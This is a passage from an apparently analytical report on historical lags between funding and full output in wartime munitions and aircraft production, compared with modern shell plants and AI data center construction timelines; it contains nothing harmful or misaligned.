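| US ammunition, First World War | April 1917, entry into the war | November 1918, full-scale production begins | 19 | The war ended before output could peak |
| British aircraft | April 1938, approval of 12,000 planes | March 1944, peak | 71 | Bombing and a shortage of workers slowed the later stages |
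| German aircraft | 1938, decision to concentrate on a few types | 1944, peak year | About 72 | Heavy investment began before the war |
| US ammunition, Korean War | June 1950, outbreak of war | Spring 1951 or later, plants working again | Over 9 | The plants already existed |
| Rheinmetall shell plant, Germany | February 2024, groundbreaking | 2027, planned full output | 35 or more | The company is still increasing output |

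### The United States in 1917 and 1918

The United States entered the First World War on 6 April 1917. Whitfield writes that full-scale ammunition production took 19 months to start, which puts it in November 1918, the month of the armistice.

*Peacetime Industrial Preparedness for Wartime Ammunition Production* (Ennis, 1980) gives similar lead times: 12 months for small arms, 18 for ammunition and machine guns, and 30 for new artillery. A new artillery program that began in April 1917 would therefore have started delivering around October 1919.

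The government raised men much faster than it could arm them. It had 1.5 million in service after nine months, and the troops it sent to Europe fought largely with French equipment.

| Equipment of the American forces in Europe | Total | Made in the United States | American share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artillery pieces | 4,194 | 502 | 12% |
| Tanks | 289 | 36 | 12% |
| Airplanes | 6,345 | 1,213 | 19% |
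| Trench mortars | 2,555 | 891 | 35% |
| Automatic weapons | 124,352 | 83,868 | 67% |
| Caissons (ammunition carts) | 9,023 | 6,365 | 71% |

France also supplied almost all of the roughly 10 million artillery shells that these forces used. American factories made about 20 million artillery and mortar rounds during the war, by Ennis's figures, so most of that output must have come too late or gone elsewhere.

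Explosives and propellants were the exception. Germany had been Europe's main producer of chemicals, so after 1914 Britain and France placed huge orders with American companies. By the time the United States entered the war, its factories were already making explosives on a large scale. Allied orders before 1940 gave the American aircraft industry a similar head start in the Second World War.

Output was low in 1918 partly because American officials designed their programs to peak in 1919 and 1920, and accepted fewer weapons in 1917 and 1918 as a result. Ennis calls this farsighted, and quotes Benedict Crowell, the wartime Assistant Secretary of War, who argued in 1919 that the prospect of so many American weapons helped convince the German general staff that resistance was futile. Crowell had helped run the program, so he had an obvious reason to defend it. The war ended before the plan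 could deliver its full benefit, so nobody knows how long these programs would have taken to peak, and the 19-month figure for ammunition is only a lower bound.

European countries that had been at war since 1914 had more time to increase production. British factories built about ten military planes a month at the start of the war and 2,500 a month in 1918, according to Ritchie's *British Military Aircraft Production, 1935-41*. That lag of about four years is close to the American lag in the Second World War.

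Germany restored its supply of shells sooner because it had a large munitions industry to begin with. Its army used up its reserves by October 1914, two months into the war, and supplies became adequate again in the spring of 1915, about nine months after the war began. They ran short again in the summer of 1916 because the army was firing shells faster than the factories could make them, although output was by then very high.

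### Britain's slow start

Britain began rearming in the air five years before the United States did. Its aircraft industry delivered only 620 planes to the Air Ministry in 1934. In May 1935 the government launched Scheme C, which required about 3,800 planes by April 1937. Scheme F followed in March 1936 and required about 8,000 planes by April 1939.

Both schemes were meant to equip a set number of squadrons by a set date. The government became interested in industrial capacity for its own sake only after Germany annexed Austria in March 1938. About six weeks later the Cabinet approved Scheme L, which called for 12,000 planes in two years, and planners soon began working toward a capacity of 2,000 planes a month.

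Ritchie gives output both by number and by structure weight, which is roughly the weight of the airframes.

| Year | British military aircraft | Structure weight, million pounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1935 | 893 | 1.9 |
| 1936 | 1,830 | 3.8 |
| 1937 | 2,218 | 6.5 |
| 1938 | 2,828 | 9.8 |
| 1939 | 7,940 | 28.9 |
| 1941 | 20,094 | 87 |
| 1942 | 23,672 | 133 |
| 1943 | 26,263 | 185 |
| 1944 | 26,461 | 208 |

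Britain's monthly output peaked at 2,715 planes in March 1944, the same month as in the United States. This was 106 months after the launch of Scheme C and 71 months after the approval of Scheme L. The second figure is the fairer comparison with the American 45 months, because the earlier schemes were much smaller.

Measured by number of planes, British output reached half of its peak rate about as fast as American output did. British factories delivered 860 planes in March 1940 and 1,665 in July, so they passed the halfway mark no more than 27 months after the approval of Scheme L. The American industry took 29 months from its first appropriation. Measured by weight, British output took longer to reach half of its 1944 level, about 43 months from Scheme L compared with about 31 months for the American program. The British figure is based on interpolation between annual totals, which places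 the halfway point in late 1941.

### Why British output barely grew before 1938

Ritchie's main explanation is that the industry was changing from biplanes to all-metal monoplanes just as the orders arrived. The factories could not use their workers and machines efficiently until engineers had settled the new designs, and neither the firms nor the Air Ministry knew how long that would take. In October 1936 the firms had 55 experimental designs in progress and too few designers to handle them.

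A shortage of wings caused much of the trouble. In March 1938 Supermarine, the maker of the Spitfire fighter, had finished 35 fuselages but had received only four sets of wings from its subcontractors. Engines piled up as a result. By May 1938 Rolls-Royce had delivered more than 1,000 of its new Merlin engines, but only 160 had flown. Ritchie doubts that more workers or machine tools would have produced many more modern planes in 1937 or 1938.

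Most of the new monoplanes started to arrive six to nine months later than first scheduled. The firms eventually built planes faster than planned, which made up much of the delay. By 1 April 1939, the deadline for Scheme F, they had delivered 130 of the 270 Spitfire fighters due and 315 of the 492 Hurricane fighters. They had delivered the rest by August.

Aircraft output by weight rose 74 percent in 1937, but the government underestimated this growth because the Air Ministry didn't start recording weight until 1938. The new planes were much bigger, and the number delivered rose only 21 percent. Officials concluded that the firms were badly managed and forced several to replace managers. Deliveries fell slightly in the first half of 1938, climbed steeply in the second half, and nearly tripled in 1939.

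This delay differed from the American contract stall of 1940 because British firms had already signed their contracts and enlarged their factories, often with money raised from shareholders. Their unused capacity is one reason output rose so fast once the designs were ready.

### The shadow factories

In May 1936 the British government decided to build and own "shadow" factories that firms from outside the aircraft industry would run. All seven firms chosen that year were car makers, according to Hornby's *Factories and Plant* (1958), a volume of the British official history. Two of them, Austin and Rootes, ran factories that built complete planes.

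These factories began production in 1938, about two years after the decision. By then the Battle, the light bomber Austin was building, was obsolete. The planners had chosen it because a new factory needed a finished design to copy, and in 1936 only two modern bombers were nearly ready. In Germany, the car maker Adam Opel similarly finished tooling for an aging model of plane shortly before receiving orders to switch to a newer one.

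Five car makers shared production of Bristol's Mercury engine. Each made a different group of parts, and Austin and Bristol assembled the engines. This was the quickest arrangement because it avoided duplicating tools, but it left every firm dependent on the slowest. Humber had trouble making the supercharger, and by December 1937 its delays threatened the whole group's output.

All the firms reached the planned rate in October 1938, 29 months after the decision to build the factories. Together they made 96 complete engines in September 1938, about 340 in June 1939 and 747 in June 1940. Engines in the first batch of 500 cost £1,915 each. Those in the third batch cost £1,197 each, about a fifth less than Bristol's own engines.

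The Air Ministry, as the buyer, caused part of that lag. At the start of 1938 it had so few Mercury engines on order that its head of production advised the factories in the group to slow to the pace of the slowest. It ordered another 2,000 only after Germany annexed Austria. Output more than tripled within a year of the group reaching its first target.

The later shadow factories were larger. In 1938 the government approved one at Castle Bromwich, near Birmingham, to build Spitfires, and wanted large deliveries in the second half of 1940. Production was about to begin in May 1940 when the government handed the factory's management to Vickers, Supermarine's parent company. Spitfire output peaked in 1943, when the factory supplied 70 percent of the aircraft.

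### Britain at war

Within a few weeks of war breaking out in September 1939, the government raised its goal to 2,300 planes a month. The factories did not consistently reach that rate until September 1943. According to Hornby, the expansion took almost two years longer than planners had expected in 1939.

German bombing, which American factories never faced, caused some of the delay. After attacks on several aircraft factories in the summer of 1940, the government ordered firms to scatter their work among hundreds of smaller buildings. Monthly output fell from 1,665 planes in July 1940 to 1,198 in January 1941 because of bomb damage, air-raid warnings and the moves. In July 1941 it was no higher than a year earlier.

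Hornby compares government spending on aircraft factories and equipment with the output one year later.

| Year to March | Capital spending, £ million | Planes delivered in March of the next year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1940 | 21 | 1,730 |
| 1941 | 97 | 1,908 |
| 1942 | 73 | 2,264 |
| 1943 | 84 | 2,715 |
| 1944 | 62 | 1,828 |

Spending was highest in the year to March 1941, three years before output peaked. The comparison isn't exact, because the spending also covered repair shops, housing and moving factories to scattered sites. Some of the money was also badly spent. The government converted underground quarries into a factory for Bristol to protect existing engine production, but the work took so long that the first engine did not appear until September 1943, long after the heaviest air raids had ended.

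Extra output also became more expensive. Before the war, about £30 million of government and private investment raised output by 600 planes a month. After 1940, raising it by another 350 a month took at least £70 million more, excluding unrelated items, or at least four times as much for each additional plane per month. Much of the difference came from the switch to heavy bombers. A Lancaster took up more than six times the floor space of a Spitfire and needed four engines instead of one.

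The same switch explains part of the leveling off in 1943 and 1944. The number of planes rose by less than 1 percent between those years, but their total weight rose by 12 percent. Labor was the other limit. The industry's workforce had grown from 35,000 in 1935 to nearly 1.7 million in 1943, and the government cut it in 1944. In 1941 officials considered building four more heavy bomber factories but decided against it. Hornby thinks that by the time the factories were finished, they would have been redundant or impossible to staff.

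Aircraft production peaked in March 1944 in both Britain and the United States, but for partly different reasons. The American aircraft industry probably had spare capacity, while the British industry was running out of workers.

### Germany and the Speer "miracle"

German aircraft output rose from 15,409 planes in 1942 to 39,807 in 1944, despite Allied bombing. Historians have usually credited Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in February 1942 and reorganized war production. If they are right, a change in management more than doubled output within two years, which would be far quicker than anything in the American record.

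The rise looks much less sudden when measured by the weight of the planes. The table uses Ritchie's output figures, and the percentages show the change from the year before.

| Year | German aircraft | Change | Structure weight, million pounds | Change | Average pounds per plane |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1941 | 11,776 | – | 68 | – | 5,800 |
| 1942 | 15,409 | +31% | 96 | +41% | 6,200 |
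| 1943 | 24,807 | +61% | 142 | +48% | 5,700 |
| 1944 | 39,807 | +60% | 175 | +23% | 4,400 |

From 1942 to 1944 the number of planes Germany built rose by 158 percent, but their total weight rose by only 82 percent, because Germany was building smaller planes. Output by weight grew nearly as fast in 1942 as in 1943, then more slowly in 1944. Britain, which was moving toward heavier planes, built two-thirds as many planes as Germany in 1944, but their total weight was almost 20 percent greater.

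The economic historians Lutz Budrass, Jonas Scherner and Jochen Streb have argued that the important changes came before the war. Their 2005 working paper, *Demystifying the German "Armament Miracle" During World War II*, uses the annual audits of seven firms that made up about half of the German aircraft industry. In 1937 the government replaced cost-plus contracts, which paid a firm its costs plus a profit, with fixed-price contracts, which let a firm keep what it saved. In 1938 it told the firms to concentrate on a few types of plane. In a 2009 article, they add that investment in new capacity began before the war and was especially high in its early phase.

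The American lags support this argument. New American assembly plants took an average of 31 months to reach full operation. If German plants took as long, one started in January 1940 would have been fully working in August 1942, one started in the middle of 1941 early in 1944, and one started in the month Speer took office only in September 1944. Most of the factories behind the boom must therefore have been older than the reforms.

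Speer's responsibilities are another problem for the older view. The Air Ministry, which was separate from Speer's, ran aircraft production until 1944.

Better management may still have helped. Managers can rearrange a working factory in much less than 31 months, and a government can quickly raise the number of planes by ordering more fighters and fewer bombers. But the aircraft figures are poor evidence that reorganization alone can shorten a ramp to two years, because dating the German ramp from 1942 leaves out the years when Germany built the capacity.

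Germany also started closer to its peak. In 1940 its total munitions output was about 35 percent of its wartime peak, according to Ennis, while American output was about 5 percent of its own.

### Reopening old plants for Korea and Vietnam

When the Korean War began in June 1950, the United States still owned many of the ammunition plants it had built in World War II, but they were in poor condition because the Army had received little money to maintain them. The head of Army ordnance, Major General Elbert Ford, later told Congress that in 1950 the country had no industry for making the metal parts of ammunition, and that the reserve plants for powder, explosives and loading were far from ready.

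Whitfield reports that getting the ammunition base working again cost $448 million and took more than nine months. That is less than half the 19 months needed in 1917 and 1918. The government was faster even though it was trying not to disturb the civilian economy.

The Army also gained time from a huge stockpile of finished ammunition left over from the Second World War and a large store of half-finished parts it had kept when production stopped in 1945. These parts let some plants skip the early stages of manufacture.

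Restarting the plants took nine months, but meeting the Army's needs took much longer. Guns in Korea fired at higher rates than in the Second World War, and by May 1952, 23 months into the war, the ammunition stockpile was almost gone. Deliveries from new production had been slow even after Congress provided the money. In 1953 a Senate subcommittee held hearings on the shortages and concluded that the government would need a stockpile two and a half times as large as planned if it closed the plants again.

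Short planning horizons probably made the delay worse. Throughout the war, official guidelines assumed the fighting would end within six to twelve months. On that assumption, a plant that needs nine months to restart looks like a poor investment, and a new plant that needs two years looks pointless.

The Vietnam War gives a second measurement. The government had kept eleven ammunition plants running on a reduced scale after the Korean War. Reopening the others took an average of seven months per plant, and activating all the plants needed cost about $300 million. The government added plants in stages, six by 1966 and eight more by 1968, so the whole expansion took about three years.

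In the early 1960s planners expected guided bombs to replace ordinary ones, and the government disposed of the heavy machinery for forging bomb cases. When the Air Force needed ordinary bombs for the Vietnam War, it waited 18 months for the first one from new production. Keeping an idle shell plant intact seems to have saved most of a year compared with starting again, although the comparison is loose because bombs and artillery shells are different products.

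### Shells and interceptors since 2022

The closest recent equivalent of these programs is the expansion of American artillery shell production during the war in Ukraine. When Russia invaded in February 2022, the United States was making about 14,400 shells a month for 155 mm guns, the standard heavy caliber of Western armies. In May 2022 a $40 billion aid act for Ukraine became law. By January 2023 the Pentagon was planning to reach 90,000 shells a month within two years, and the Army later set a goal of 100,000 by October 2025.

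By the summer of 2025, 39 months after the aid act, output had nearly tripled to about 40,000 a month. That was 40 percent of the goal, which the Army had postponed to 2026. In the 1940s, artillery ammunition took 37 to 39 months to reach half of its peak, so the two buildups look similar in length, although the modern one was far smaller. The Army also had to rebuild part of the supply chain. The country had made no TNT since the 1980s and was only ordering a new TNT plant in late 2024.

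European governments were also too optimistic. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million artillery rounds within a year, and it had delivered about half by the deadline. Those rounds came from existing stocks as well as factories, so the shortfall does not measure production directly.

A single plant is easier to compare with the wartime ones. The German arms company Rheinmetall broke ground on a shell factory at Unterlüß, in northern Germany, in February 2024 and opened it in August 2025. That took 18 months, the same as the average time from the start of construction to the first plane at new American assembly plants in the 1940s. At the opening, Rheinmetall planned to make 25,000 shells in 2025, 140,000 in 2026 and 350,000 a year from 2027. If it keeps to that schedule, the factory will reach full output at least 35 months after groundbreaking, compared with the wartime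 average of 31.

Missile production has grown more slowly. Lockheed Martin makes the PAC-3 MSE, the most advanced interceptor for the Patriot air-defense system, and delivered about 500 in 2024 and 620 in 2025. In January 2026, the company and the Pentagon announced a seven-year agreement to raise output from about 600 a year to 2,000. American aircraft factories increased their monthly deliveries by a slightly larger factor in the two years after Pearl Harbor, but their expansion had begun a year and a half before the attack.

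## What set the length of the lag, and could money shorten it?

Reopening an idle ammunition plant during the Vietnam War took about seven months, while a new aircraft assembly plant in the 1940s took 31 months to reach full operation. Most of the difference probably came from steps that the idle plant's owners had completed years earlier. A government could pay to shorten some of these steps, and spending early helped a great deal, but money did less to shorten the long period between the first finished unit and full output.

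### The stages of the lag

The lag for a new factory has six parts. The government and a company first agree on a contract. Builders put up the factory, toolmakers make its machinery, and managers hire and train a workforce. After the first delivery, workers and managers learn to build faster, and suppliers have to deliver thousands of different components at matching rates.

| Stage | Timing in the American aircraft program | What could run alongside it |
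| --- | --- | --- |
| Contracting | 9 to 10 months from Roosevelt's call to the bomber-plant contracts | Buying tools and materials |
| Construction | About 9 months from spending on buildings to floor space in use | Tooling and hiring |
| Tooling | About as long as construction, for engine plants | Construction and hiring |
| Staffing | Continued throughout the expansion | Every other stage |
| Learning | Part of the 13 months from first plane to full operation | Coordination of parts |
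| Coordination of parts | Part of the same 13 months | Learning |

The nine-month figure for construction comes from *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023), a study of wartime aircraft plants. Spending on buildings best predicted the floor space a plant was using nine months later. Spending on equipment and buildings rose in the same months, which suggests that firms ran construction and tooling in parallel.

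Across all kinds of projects, converting a factory was usually faster than building a new one, but not always. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, converting a car-engine factory to aircraft engines took about 23 months, the same as building a new engine plant and bringing it into full operation. The car company already had its building, but it had to wait for special machinery, which took about as long to make as a new plant took to build.

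Companies could also hire workers before they needed them. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, report that aircraft firms hired inexperienced people early, and that experienced workers then spent much of their time training them. This lowered output per worker in 1942.

Learning could not start until a plant was building something, so learning was the hardest stage to overlap with the earlier ones. Coordination was difficult because so many firms took part. One estimate in *The Production Record* puts the number of aircraft subcontractors at more than 162,000, and a shortage of parts or machine tools at any of them could hold up an otherwise complete plane.

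### Why faster construction saved so little

Take an invented bomber plant, modeled on the wartime averages, that reaches full operation 40 months after the funding decision.

1. Contracting takes 9 months.
2. Construction takes 9 months and the machinery takes 7. Both start when the company signs the contract, so together they take 9 months.
3. Installing the machinery and finishing the first plane takes another 9 months.
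4. Output then climbs for 13 months until the plant is in full operation.

If the builders worked twice as fast, they would finish in 4.5 months. The machinery would still take 7 months, so the second step would shrink only from 9 months to 7. The plant would reach full operation after 38 months instead of 40, or 5 percent sooner. If the machinery had also taken 9 months, faster construction would not have shortened the total time.

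| What becomes twice as fast | Months to first plane | Months to full operation | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 27 | 40 | – |
| Construction | 25 | 38 | 5% |
| Construction and machinery | 22.5 | 35.5 | 11% |
| Contracting | 22.5 | 35.5 | 11% |
| The climb from first plane to full operation | 27 | 33.5 | 16% |

After Pearl Harbor the Army Air Forces put plant construction on a 24-hour schedule and accepted the extra cost. In this example, even doubling the construction speed would have brought full operation forward by only two months. Halving the time it took to sign the contract would have saved more than twice as much time, at much lower cost.

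### Head starts

Early spending could eliminate whole stages of the later lag. Britain and France ordered more than 1,500 American planes between the spring of 1938 and September 1939, and about 6,000 combat planes in April and May 1940 alone. By the end of June 1940 they had also committed $72 million to extending American plants and speeding up production. That is less than 2 percent of the $3.84 billion that the government and private firms invested in American aircraft plants from 1940 to 1945.

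The official air historians thought this early expansion brought the American production peak forward by as much as a year. They gave no calculation, but a rough check suggests that a year is plausible for engines. The Air Corps reported that the foreign orders had increased the country's capacity to build aircraft engines about fourfold, mostly before the enlarged American program of June 1940. In the logistic curve fitted to aircraft output, production roughly triples each year while it is far below its ceiling. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about 15 months.

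A year looks like too high an estimate of the head start for airframes, because their floor space grew by only 28 percent during 1939. It grew by another 87 percent in 1940, but American orders caused some of that growth. Officials expected engines to hold up the whole program, so a head start on engines may have mattered more than the airframe figures suggest.

The head start delayed deliveries of some of the American air arm's own planes. In March 1940 the air arm accepted this delay and agreed to let the British and French order its newest models, including the B-17 and B-24 bombers. General Arnold's staff had concluded that the extra factory capacity was worth the wait. The foreign buyers also agreed to share information on how the planes performed in combat.

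The trial contracts called "educational orders" played a much smaller part in the aircraft program. The War Department had asked for them since 1927, but Congress provided little money before 1939. Congress appropriated $34.5 million for fiscal years 1939 to 1941, of which the Air Corps received $14.5 million, none of it before 1940. The department's planners thought the rest of the Army needed the practice more. Aircraft companies also opposed giving such orders to car makers because they feared new competitors.

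Most of the Air Corps's share, $11 million, came in 1941 and went to Ford, Chrysler and Hudson to prepare them for work on heavy bombers. The government signed the contracts for the first bomber plants that February and March, so the trial orders came little or no earlier than the real ones. Ford still started slowly at Willow Run. These orders therefore provide little evidence that trial contracts shortened the aircraft ramp, but they came too late to test the idea fairly.

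### What government finance sped up

Private investors would not pay for most of the new plants. Even after Congress passed the tax changes that ended the contract stall of 1940, many companies and banks refused to take the risk that remained. The government offered three main arrangements:

- A company that wanted to own its plant could borrow from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender.
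- A company could borrow the money, and the government would repay the full cost in up to five yearly installments and then take ownership.
- The government could build the plant itself, usually through a subsidiary of the same lender called the Defense Plant Corporation, and lease it to a company.

The third arrangement was the most common. By February 1941 federal money for new aircraft plants was almost ten times private money, and over the whole war the government provided 89 percent of the investment. About 61 percent of the spending that the Army Air Forces supervised went to machinery and equipment, and 35 percent to buildings.

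This money sped up the decision to build. Alcoa, then the country's only producer of new aluminum, had drawn criticism for expanding too slowly. When the Defense Plant Corporation offered it profitable, low-risk contracts, Alcoa started building new plants. Landon-Lane and Rockoff report that its production tripled between 1941 and 1943. Government ownership also made it possible to build far more aircraft plants than companies would have wanted to own after the war.

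Money was less effective at getting finished plants to produce. At the start of 1943 the industry had 70 percent of the airframe floor space it would have that December, but its output by weight was only about half the 1944 level. In December 1942 the four new bomber plants, still starting up, were running at a fifth of capacity or less. Even some established plants had spare capacity. In May 1942 Lockheed, Boeing and North American were running parts of their operations only five days a week.

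More money could not rescue a badly chosen project either. The government spent over $23 million on a New Orleans plant for Andrew Higgins, the boatbuilder whose shipyard contract it had canceled in 1942, but the plant built only two cargo planes before the war ended.

The car industry had tools, managers and workers that the aircraft program needed, but no company would give up car production unless its competitors did the same. So the government paid for new factories and tools for the car companies, which kept using many of their existing tools to make cars. In 1941 the industry built $3.7 billion worth of cars and trucks and $0.9 billion worth of munitions. Its leaders maintained that only 10 or 15 percent of their machine tools could make munitions.

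The War Production Board then banned production of passenger cars and light trucks after 31 January 1942. By June the industry had converted 66 percent of its machine tools. The ban freed capacity that the earlier contracts had not used, along with steel, aluminum and other materials that car makers had been using.

### Management or materials?

The five leading airframe companies averaged 3,500 employees at the end of 1938 and over 100,000 at the end of 1943. *The Production Record* quotes a study that counted the time needed to expand management among the main limits on the speed of the aircraft program. The companies started with few experienced managers and had to spread them across branch plants hundreds or thousands of miles from the home office, while other managers left for the armed forces and some engineers left to start their own firms.

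High turnover added to the work. To increase employment by 1,000 people, aircraft manufacturers had to hire 1,900 in 1941 and 2,100 in 1942.

Officials disagreed about how much of the delay was management's fault. In March 1943 Charles E. Wilson, the chairman of the Aircraft Production Board, told Roosevelt that management was the main reason aircraft output was behind. The Army Air Forces and the manufacturers blamed shortages of materials, and the manufacturers complained most about aluminum. War Production Board officials replied that companies were ordering aluminum at the wrong times, keeping poor track of their stocks, and hoarding.

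Aluminum was certainly scarce in 1942. Robert Lovett, a senior War Department official, reported that March that Ford could double its daily output of large engines if it could get enough aluminum. The government had paid for a major expansion of aluminum production in 1941, but Roosevelt's new aircraft goals made those plans obsolete in January 1942. Total aluminum production was also a poor guide to what a factory could use, because a company might need forgings or high-strength sheet when the mills had only other forms to offer.

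But the Army Air Forces had a reason to emphasize material shortages, since it was arguing the manufacturers' case before the agencies that distributed aluminum. At other times it blamed inefficient managers and insisted that companies replace executives. After the summer of 1943, aluminum shortages held back aircraft production only in isolated cases, and by the end of the year the government had canceled three new plants for shaping the metal. Materials were probably the tighter limit in 1942, while management problems lasted longer. The two are hard to separate because companies that managed their stocks poorly hoarded materials, which left other companies short.

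### Did pressure make the plants more productive?

In January 1943 Boeing's Seattle plant needed 35,400 hours of labor to build a B-17 airframe. A year later it needed 18,600. Republic's hours for a P-47 fighter fell even faster, from 22,200 to 9,100. Gains like these let output keep rising after the plants had stopped adding workers, so anything that sped up the gains would have shortened the time to peak output.

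Ilzetzki (2024), in the published version of *Learning by Necessity*, tested whether heavier government demand caused such gains. The data come from monthly reports that manufacturers had to send to the Army Air Forces. They cover 61 plants and 83 models of plane, or 204 production lines, counting each model at each plant as one line. The reports give the floor space in use and the labor hours spent on the last plane delivered each month, including hours at outside firms that made sections of it.

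Plants that have built more planes usually build them in fewer hours. Economists have often attributed this to learning, but comparing output with productivity would overstate the effect of learning, because the government also sent orders to the plants it expected to deliver quickly. Ilzetzki found that production lines with more accumulated output had already been more productive during the previous twelve months.

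Ilzetzki solved this by using changes in demand that had little to do with any one plant. For a bomber line, the study measured how many bombers all the other lines in the country built each month. When commanders wanted more bombers and fewer trainers, orders rose across bomber plants, including the inefficient ones. The study then estimated how each line's productivity responded to the part of its output that these national shifts predicted. It also adjusted for permanent differences between lines and for changes that affected all of them in the same month.

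The main estimates appear in Ilzetzki's online appendix. They give the percentage gain in productivity twelve months after demand rose by 1 percent.

| Plants | Planes per hour of labor | Output relative to labor and floor space combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Lower initial use of capacity | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Higher initial use of capacity | 0.52 | 0.50 |

A plant that had to build 10 percent more planes would raise its output per hour by about 5 percent within a year, so it would need only about 5 percent more labor. The gain was almost twice as large in plants that had started the war working closest to their limits. Ilzetzki argues that better methods save a busy plant more money because it would otherwise have to pay overtime and wear out its equipment to increase output.

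The plants did make such changes. By the end of the war, nearly half had adopted some form of mass production, according to newspapers and company reports. The share of labor hours worked at outside firms rose from 10 to 30 percent, and the busy plants outsourced more of their work when demand increased. Companies also tried to reduce absenteeism with bonuses, better working conditions and child care. Ilzetzki found almost no link between a plant's productivity growth and employment at its modification center, which suggests that the plants didn't just appear more productive because they left more work to those centers.

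The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for planes per hour runs from about 0.25 to 0.76, and the 2023 draft estimated the effect at about a third of a percent. The study excludes lines that ran for less than six months or built fewer than 100 planes. Its results therefore apply to plants that were already producing, and are not evidence that larger orders would have helped a new plant deliver its first plane sooner. Even in working plants, the gains built up over most of a year.

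### Did central planning make the ramp possible?

Many historians credit central planning, particularly the Controlled Materials Plan, for the ramp in production. Before the plan, officials rated contracts by importance, and suppliers had to fill the highest-rated orders first. Officials gave so many contracts the top rating that it no longer showed suppliers which orders to fill first, and they had to keep adding higher ratings.

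The new plan rationed steel, copper and aluminum instead. Seven claimants, including the Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission, told the War Production Board how much they needed. The Board compared their requests with the expected supply and gave each a fixed amount. The claimants divided their amounts among their main contractors, who passed shares on to subcontractors. Each share came with a number that entitled its holder to buy that much metal from a mill.

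Eliot Janeway, whose 1951 book did most to establish the plan's reputation, pointed to the rise in munitions output after officials introduced it, from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943 at constant prices. But Landon-Lane and Rockoff show that the timing is lost in these annual totals. The Board announced the plan in November 1942, tried it out in April 1943 and made it compulsory only in July 1943, when monthly munitions output was already at 86 percent of its wartime peak.

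The shortages were also easing by then. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminum production in October, because orders were falling. In the third quarter of 1943, the agencies passed on to their contractors only 93 percent of the carbon steel the Board had allotted them. If they had been desperate for steel, they would presumably have used it all.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff also searched the monthly figures for changes in trend. Total munitions output began to grow faster in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and stopped growing in late 1943 or early 1944. Ammunition was the only category whose growth sped up again between those dates, in February 1943, before the plan's trial began.

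The timing is good evidence that the plan did not cause most of the ramp, but it cannot rule out a smaller benefit. Growth normally slows as output nears its ceiling, so a useful plan might have delayed the slowdown without producing a visible acceleration. When Landon-Lane and Rockoff accounted for the falling number of unemployed workers, the estimated effect of the plan was positive for every category except aircraft, but none of these estimates was precise enough to distinguish from zero.

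The official air historians rated the plan more highly, crediting it with a smoother flow of materials. Aluminum stopped being a general problem for aircraft makers at about the time the plan became compulsory. But better ways of shaping the metal arrived in the same period, and the office that distributed some kinds of aluminum to aircraft plants did not fully enforce the plan during its first two quarters.

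Gropman, in *Industrial Mobilization*, agrees that effective control came late but sees the delay as one reason production was lower than it could have been. In August 1939 the government set up its first agency to study mobilization, but it did not set up its final supervisory agency until May 1943. The last of the military's prewar plans for industry was just 18 pages long and assumed that mobilization would begin on the day war broke out. Gropman does not estimate how much the delay reduced output.

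Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that production may have started slowly simply because factories take time to build. They compare the mobilization to the California gold rush because companies and workers responded to high profits and wages. Corporate profits after taxes rose by about 40 percent between 1939 and 1942. The comparison understates the role of the government, which paid for most of the aircraft plants and forced the car industry to convert to war production. Their evidence is much stronger against the Controlled Materials Plan than against government direction in general.

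The dates fit the building-time explanation fairly well. At average wartime speeds, plant expansions and new engine plants started in January 1942 would have reached full operation between October and December 1943. That is about when total munitions output leveled off, although cuts in orders also helped end the growth.

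## How long does AI compute take from funding to operation today?

Four of the largest private AI data centers started since 2024 had their first part working 4 to 16 months after construction began. They took, or will take, 15 to 49 months to reach full size. Public supercomputers are much smaller but have often taken longer. Three recent ones took 20 to 63 months from the funding decision, or the nearest public date, to full use.

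Companies rarely publish the date they commit money to a data center, so the private lags below start with construction and leave out earlier planning and negotiation. A data center also adds to the stock of computing capacity, whereas a weapons factory produces a flow of weapons. Its first working building therefore corresponds to a factory's first delivery, and its full planned capacity corresponds to a factory's full operation.

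Most of the dates for private projects come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large sites using satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) separates the power the servers can draw (IT power) from the power of the whole facility, which includes cooling and is typically about 1.3 times as large. Sizes below are IT power unless noted. They are approximate, and Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

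Some of the dates are estimates too. When a satellite image shows a finished roof, Epoch AI assumes that the building starts operating 150 days later, or later than that if cooling or power equipment is missing. Some companies also count a site as operational from the day it draws power, while others count from the day a cluster of accelerators is online.

### The stages of a data center build

A developer first needs land and permits, and permit times vary widely. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe got a permit for a 360-megawatt (MW) gas power plant six days after applying, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. In New Jersey, opponents have repeatedly blocked an air permit for the engines that would power a data center for Microsoft. If the developer has to apply for the stricter kind of permit, that alone would take years.

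The power connection requires several steps. Memphis's utility, MLGW, requires a grid impact study for any new load of 5 MW or more (MLGW, 2025). The customer then pays for transmission line upgrades and a new substation, and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies the city, has to approve the load.

Builders construct the data center while the utility works on the power connection. They can order the AI chips later because chips have a shorter lead time than buildings. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives rough lead times for purchases of different sizes.

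| What the buyer needs | Investment | Lead time, years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Purchased GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |

Most of the money therefore goes to the part that arrives fastest. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of server power typically cost about $44 billion in late 2025, including $30 billion for IT hardware. A government that spent two-thirds of its budget on accelerators on the first day would have to store them for a long time before the building was ready, and newer chips might be on sale by then.

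Installation and testing come last. For one large Texas campus, Epoch AI assumes six months between the end of construction and full operation. At Abilene, the first racks of accelerators arrived in June 2025, and the first building was fully operational about three months later. The fastest case is xAI's first cluster in Memphis, where training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips. The cluster may still have been growing when training began.

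### Colossus in Memphis

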